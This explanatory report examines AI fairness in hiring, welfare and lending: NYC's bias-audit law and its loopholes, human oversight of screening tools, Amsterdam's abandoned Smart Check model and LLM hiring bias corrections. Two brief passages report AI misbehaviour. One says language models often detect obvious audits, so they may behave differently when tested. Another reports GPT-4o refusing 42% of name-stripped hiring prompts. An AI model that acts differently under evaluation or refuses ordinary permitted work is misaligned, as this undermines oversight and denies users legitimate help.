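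The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner told the City Council that the agency had received few complaints and was not expert in AI or discrimination. She added that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to make up for this lack of expertise.

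The New York State Comptroller's audit of the agency's work, published in December 2025, found a simpler reason for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

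The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. One company could account for several of these. The agency had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

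The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a consulting firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. But they also report the agency's view that there was no evidence of widespread violations.

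The agency has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But early priorities have included pricing and subscriptions, and even with more staff, the agency will not find unreported violations unless it looks for them.

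City lawmakers have not changed the audit rules. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the agency, with its own complaint portal, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Connecticut based parts of its law on New York's but left out the audit requirement. Starting in October 2027, employers there must notify people about automated tools, and courts may consider any bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

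### How a biased system can pass

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but an audit can follow every rule and still miss bias. Audits do reveal some disparities. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they reviewed. But an employer that wants a favorable result has several ways to get one, and some employers will get one by accident.

One problem is the use of the median for tools that produce scores. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores:

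| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Interviewed | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.92, although applicants in group A are three times as likely to get an interview. Employers often set their own cutoffs, so two companies with the same tool and the same published ratio could treat applicants very differently.

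The law also allows auditors to pool data from different jobs and employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analysis. An applicant to JetBlue learns almost nothing about JetBlue from such an audit.

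Bommasani and colleagues found that ratios for Black applicants in the pymetrics data ranged from 0.94 in sales to 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the second figure covers only eight positions. Sarah Bana, a co-author, told Dunham that the legal risk lies with the employer, not the vendor (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). An employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit could therefore be liable for a disparity it has never seen.

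When there is too little data on real applicants, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which produces similar results for every group however biased the real tool is. Invented applications have another weakness when the tool is a language model, because these models often detect an obvious audit.

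Missing information about applicants can change the result too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked it for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them actually belong to group a, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected in a / (applicants in a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected in a + x) / (applicants in a + x)

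Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The audit would report a ratio of 0.9 between the women's selection rate and the men's. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95/150 = 63% and the ratio 1.27.

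By this method, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. The method assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Those ratios were still too uncertain to show whether the tool met the four-fifths rule.

The law also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so it can't exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. The auditors in those cases had used a different comparison group, often because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison.

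Some companies still present these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of audits in a standard format, and tests that cover more protected groups. Auditors could learn more if they also had to report results for each job at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Employers might respond by keeping their more thorough tests under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did. DLA Piper already suggests a privileged review of existing audits.

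None of these evaluations measured whether the law changed whom employers hired. New York's auditors only have to calculate ratios, and nobody has to explain or improve a low one. The outside study of the care-management algorithm, by contrast, found the cause of the disparity and led to a corrected version.

### Recruiters and software at Jobindex

Under New York's definition, human judgment is a reason not to audit a tool. This makes sense only if people correct the tool's mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) tested whether they do at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

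Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can check or skip. Either way, they can then search the database themselves. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and genders from the recruiters.

Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. To judge the software alone, the researchers imagined that Jobindex had automatically contacted its top suggestions, choosing as many people as the recruiter actually contacted.

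| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters improved on the software's list. In the 37,070 vacancies where they checked it, the software's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, and the people the recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.79. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the improvement.

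The evidence that recruiters do better with the list than without it is weaker. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. They may have skipped it more often for jobs where they would have contacted fewer women anyway. Jobindex could test whether the list helps by hiding it for a random selection of vacancies.

It is unclear how recruiters balanced their choices without seeing anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have wanted a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. Recruiters may instead have noticed relevant experience that the software had undervalued. The software may have learned old preferences from a period when recruiters still saw names and photos. Closer reading went along with better balance. The ratio was 0.65 among suggestions that recruiters only saw, 0.74 among those they opened, and 0.79 among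 those they contacted.

Kaya and Bogers found no sign that balance made the matches worse, since candidates responded positively about as often when the list was more balanced. They don't know whom employers hired. Their averages also combine occupations with very different results, as New York's pooled audits do. Men were more likely than women to hear from a recruiter in 74 of 87 fields. Among people with CVs in telecommunications, women were 0.37 times as likely as men to hear from one, while in executive management they were 1.39 times as likely.

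### Experiments in which people followed biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. With no recommendations, or unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race equally often. When the recommendations favored one race, people favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor.

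The participants in that experiment were not necessarily recruiters, but professional experience may not help. The European Commission's research service ran an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair, and were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system led to less gender bias, though the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

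Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and it is well documented in aviation and medicine. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it requires providers to design them so that reviewers can "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers are the wrong party to bear this duty, or at least should not bear it alone, because automation bias also depends on a reviewer's motivation and working conditions, which the employer or bank using the system controls. They add that regulators will struggle to prove that automation bias affected a decision, because they would often need to know what the unbiased decision would have been.

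Reviewers can also rely too little on software, or disregard it selectively. The US mortgage underwriters described earlier overruled the software more often to the disadvantage of minority applicants. In a 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues, cited by Kaya and Bogers, people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias for some occupations, but not for others where people strongly preferred one gender. A reviewer may therefore remove a tool's bias, pass it on or add a new one.

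### Why the results differ

Reviewers can correct a biased recommendation only if they can see that it is wrong. The candidates in the Washington experiment were equally qualified, so nothing in a single résumé showed that the AI's advice was wrong. At Jobindex, recruiters could compare each CV with the vacancy and reject a poor match, even if they did not know that the software favored men.

Someone who reviews one case at a time can almost never detect a disparity between groups. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of women. A reviewer who sees ten of each can't distinguish that gap from chance, but someone who sees the results for 1,000 of each almost certainly can. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends several layers of oversight. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, while others monitor totals over days or weeks and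 can have the system retrained or redesigned. An audit can supply those totals, so it complements human review and shouldn't be waived just because a reviewer is present.

The time reviewers have also matters. Jobindex's recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people. In busy periods their managers told them to spend less time on each vacancy, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the balance varied from month to month. The positions that pymetrics screened received an average of 2,404 applications each. Bommasani and colleagues think people can't feasibly review that many, so there was little chance that anyone would notice a mistake about most of the applicants the software didn't recommend.

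The Jobindex recruiters could also look beyond the list, and the people they found that way were the most balanced group in the study. The Washington participants could choose only from the candidates they were shown. A recruiter who sees only the applicants a screening tool has approved is in an even worse position. This recruiter has the authority to overrule the tool but no practical way to do it, because they never see the people it wrongly rejected. Gaube and colleagues warn that arrangements like this create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but can't.

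An employer can check whether its reviewers reduce the disparity in a tool's recommendations by recording those recommendations and the reviewers' decisions separately, then comparing the impact ratios for each job. If the two ratios are the same, the reviewers are not reducing the disparity. To test whether they are able to, the employer could give them a random sample of rejected applications with the scores hidden and see whom they would have interviewed.

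## Whether corrections hold up after deployment

Developers usually test a fairness correction on records they already have. Once a system is in use, it scores new people, managers change its settings, and its decisions can alter the records of people it will score later. Any of these can reopen a gap that the developer had closed.

A correction tuned to one approval threshold may not hold at another. The lender in the single-threshold example requires a 75% chance of repayment, and approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. If it raises the requirement to 85% in a recession, it approves 60% of A and 20% of B. The ratio of B's approval rate to A's falls from 0.75 to 0.33, although the model and the applicants have not changed.

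A later step can also undo a correction. Suppose a corrected résumé screener passes half of the men and half of the women, and the employer then rejects everyone with a gap in their work history. If this removes 10% of the men who passed and 30% of the women who passed, 45% of all men and 35% of all women get an interview, and the whole process fails the four-fifths rule. LinkedIn ran its re-ranking last partly to avoid this problem.

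### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, Smart Check, is an unusually well-documented case of a correction that failed in use. The city gave code and test results to journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and two partners. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people, be right more often and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

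Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. The first version did not meet this standard:

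| First version | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. In the last row, the disparity is reversed, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

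The developers then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and a finding that a case warranted investigation. This almost eliminated the gap the city was trying to close. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Several bodies the city consulted, including the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice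 did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that warranted investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

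The excess flags probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose 70 of 1,000 new applications warrant investigation, and the first version is as accurate as it was for Dutch applicants in the test. It would correctly flag about 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

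The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrong flags instead of 80. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval for the same 22% relative difference would just exclude zero. The people who judged the flags may also have contributed, since the city admitted that its label for suspicious cases was open to interpretation.

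Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Stopping was defensible because wrong flags led to real investigations, but it returned the work to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Another Dutch municipality also stopped developing a welfare model because it could not rule out bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients*.

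### Medical images from other hospitals

A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere applies it to a new population. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The collections differed greatly; for example, about 40% of the Boston X-rays showed no disease, compared with 10% of the California ones.

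On new X-rays from Boston, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several correction methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy, though in some cases they made the models' probability estimates less reliable for one group than for another.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but this was not true of fairness. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, such as age or race. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The developer's fairness test would therefore have been a good guide for another hospital in only about half of the combinations.

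A gap can open because the new setting affects one group more than another. An uncorrected model trained in California was almost equally likely to call sick men and sick women healthy. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The corrections that transferred best removed demographic information from the features a model extracts. In one such method, a second network predicts the patient's group from those features, and training penalizes the model when the prediction is correct. Across 42 tests on outside data, models corrected this way had the smallest average fairness gaps. Choosing the finished model that encodes the least about patients' groups also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data.

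This is promising, but Yang and colleagues used archived images and did not follow any model in a working hospital. They also warn against removing medically relevant information, such as a patient's sex in breast cancer. At the time, the FDA did not require developers to test clinical models at outside hospitals, so a buyer had reason to test the model on its own patients first.

### When extra loans lower credit scores

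Some corrections work exactly as designed and still leave the group worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a lender applies a fairness constraint. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, so the expected change for someone with probability p of repaying is:

expected change = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

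Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The lender is stricter, because a default costs it four times what a good loan earns, and approves only people with at least an 80% chance. In a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 700 have a 40% chance. The average score in the group depends on how many of them get loans:

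| Loans | Who gets them | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Everyone at 90% | +3.5 |
| 300 | Everyone at 90% or 70% | +4.5 |
| 400 | As above, plus 100 people at 40% | +0.5 |
| 500 | As above, plus 200 people at 40% | −3.5 |

The lender makes 100 loans to the small group under its own rule, and some pressure to lend more would help that group. But if the lender approves half of a much larger group and has to meet demographic parity, it would lose less by making close to 500 loans in the small group than by turning away good customers in the large one. The small group would then end up with lower scores than if it had received no loans.

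Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal true-positive rates can also raise or lower a group's scores, and that neither criterion is always better for the group. They suggest that a lender could instead maximize the group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would make up to 300 loans.

The case for a fairness constraint is stronger when the lender underestimates a group, because the lender turns away people who would gain from a loan. Thin credit files may lead lenders to underestimate some minority applicants. Over many rounds of lending, though, misjudgment may be harder to overcome. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) found that fair policies can make groups converge over time, but almost never do if the lender misjudges the groups to different degrees.

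These results come from models of lending rather than observations of borrowers. Liu and colleagues checked their model against credit scores from 2003, but they assumed how much scores would rise or fall, and that being refused a loan would have no effect on average. A lender that wants to know whether its extra loans help people has to track those borrowers' scores.

### Language models in realistic prompts

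Companies that use language models often try to correct bias by adding an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions in the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, which used realistic prompts.

With a bare prompt, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favored Black candidates. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers instructed them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

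Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

Karvonen and Marks then corrected four open models internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and the correction changes them in four steps:

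1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race or gender of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the averages, which gives a direction u along which the model encodes race or gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

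If texts about White people average 4 along the direction and texts about Black people average 2, the correction puts every applicant at 3 and leaves everything else unchanged.

Gaps in the realistic prompts fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The correction also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

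*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* adds some support for working on race directly. In its mortgage tests, shifting a model's activations along the difference between Black and White names could turn approvals into denials. Shifting them along the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect.

An employer that rents a closed model cannot make an internal correction, because only the developer can change the model's activations. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. Karvonen and Marks got better results, but their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and they tested only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women.

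Experiments from 2026 support the doubts about instructing models to avoid bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models Japanese résumés and found that they scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference. Removing names nearly eliminated the gap, but GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the prompts without names. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions only partly reduced bias and made the models' answers less like those they gave when they did not know a person's race or gender.

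*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in job advertisements led models to favor non-White candidates, while coded language about cultural fit disadvantaged them. An instruction that an employer has tuned to one advertisement could therefore fail on the next. Some newer models may need little correction, since Roy and colleagues found little or no bias based on candidates' names, but an employer can confirm this only by testing with its own prompts.

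### What monitoring can detect

The best-documented lasting correction is the removal of race from the kidney function equations used for US transplants. Every hospital follows the same national rule and nobody retrains the formula, so the correction can fail in fewer ways. A model that changes or moves between sites needs monitoring because its correction may stop working.

Monitoring detects large gaps quickly and small ones slowly. The table shows roughly how many cases an organization needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, using the usual 5% significance level, if the error rate in one group is 10%:

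| Error rate in the other group | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3,800 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 20% | 200 |

By the same calculation, detecting a gap like the one between men and women in Amsterdam, 10% against 12.2%, requires about 3,200 people in each group. That is four times as many as the pilot covered, and collecting them would have taken the city a year or more, so De Koning's request for 12 months was statistically reasonable.

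Only relevant cases count toward these totals, so a hospital comparing how often a model misses a collapsed lung needs patients who have one. Such patients accounted for 3.4% of the Boston X-rays, so finding 680 cases per group would take about 20,000 X-rays per group. A lender has to wait a year or two to see who defaults. Amsterdam would have had to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications to learn what the model missed.

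Checking more often increases the chance of a false alarm. A perfectly fair model tested every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Fan and Wang warn that some teams respond to false alarms by retraining, which wastes effort and can make predictions worse.

Some warning signs appear much sooner because they don't depend on outcomes. If a city expects to flag 7% of applications and the model flags 14%, the first 200 applications will produce about 28 flags instead of 14, which is very unlikely to be chance. A change in the mix of applicants or in selection rates by group can also show up within weeks.

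Language models are easier to monitor for the effects of applicants' names. An employer can create thousands of matched applications and run them through its own prompt and job advertisements whenever it changes the wording or the vendor updates the model. Each run takes hours instead of months, and the employer can find a problem without waiting for real applicants to be wrongly rejected.
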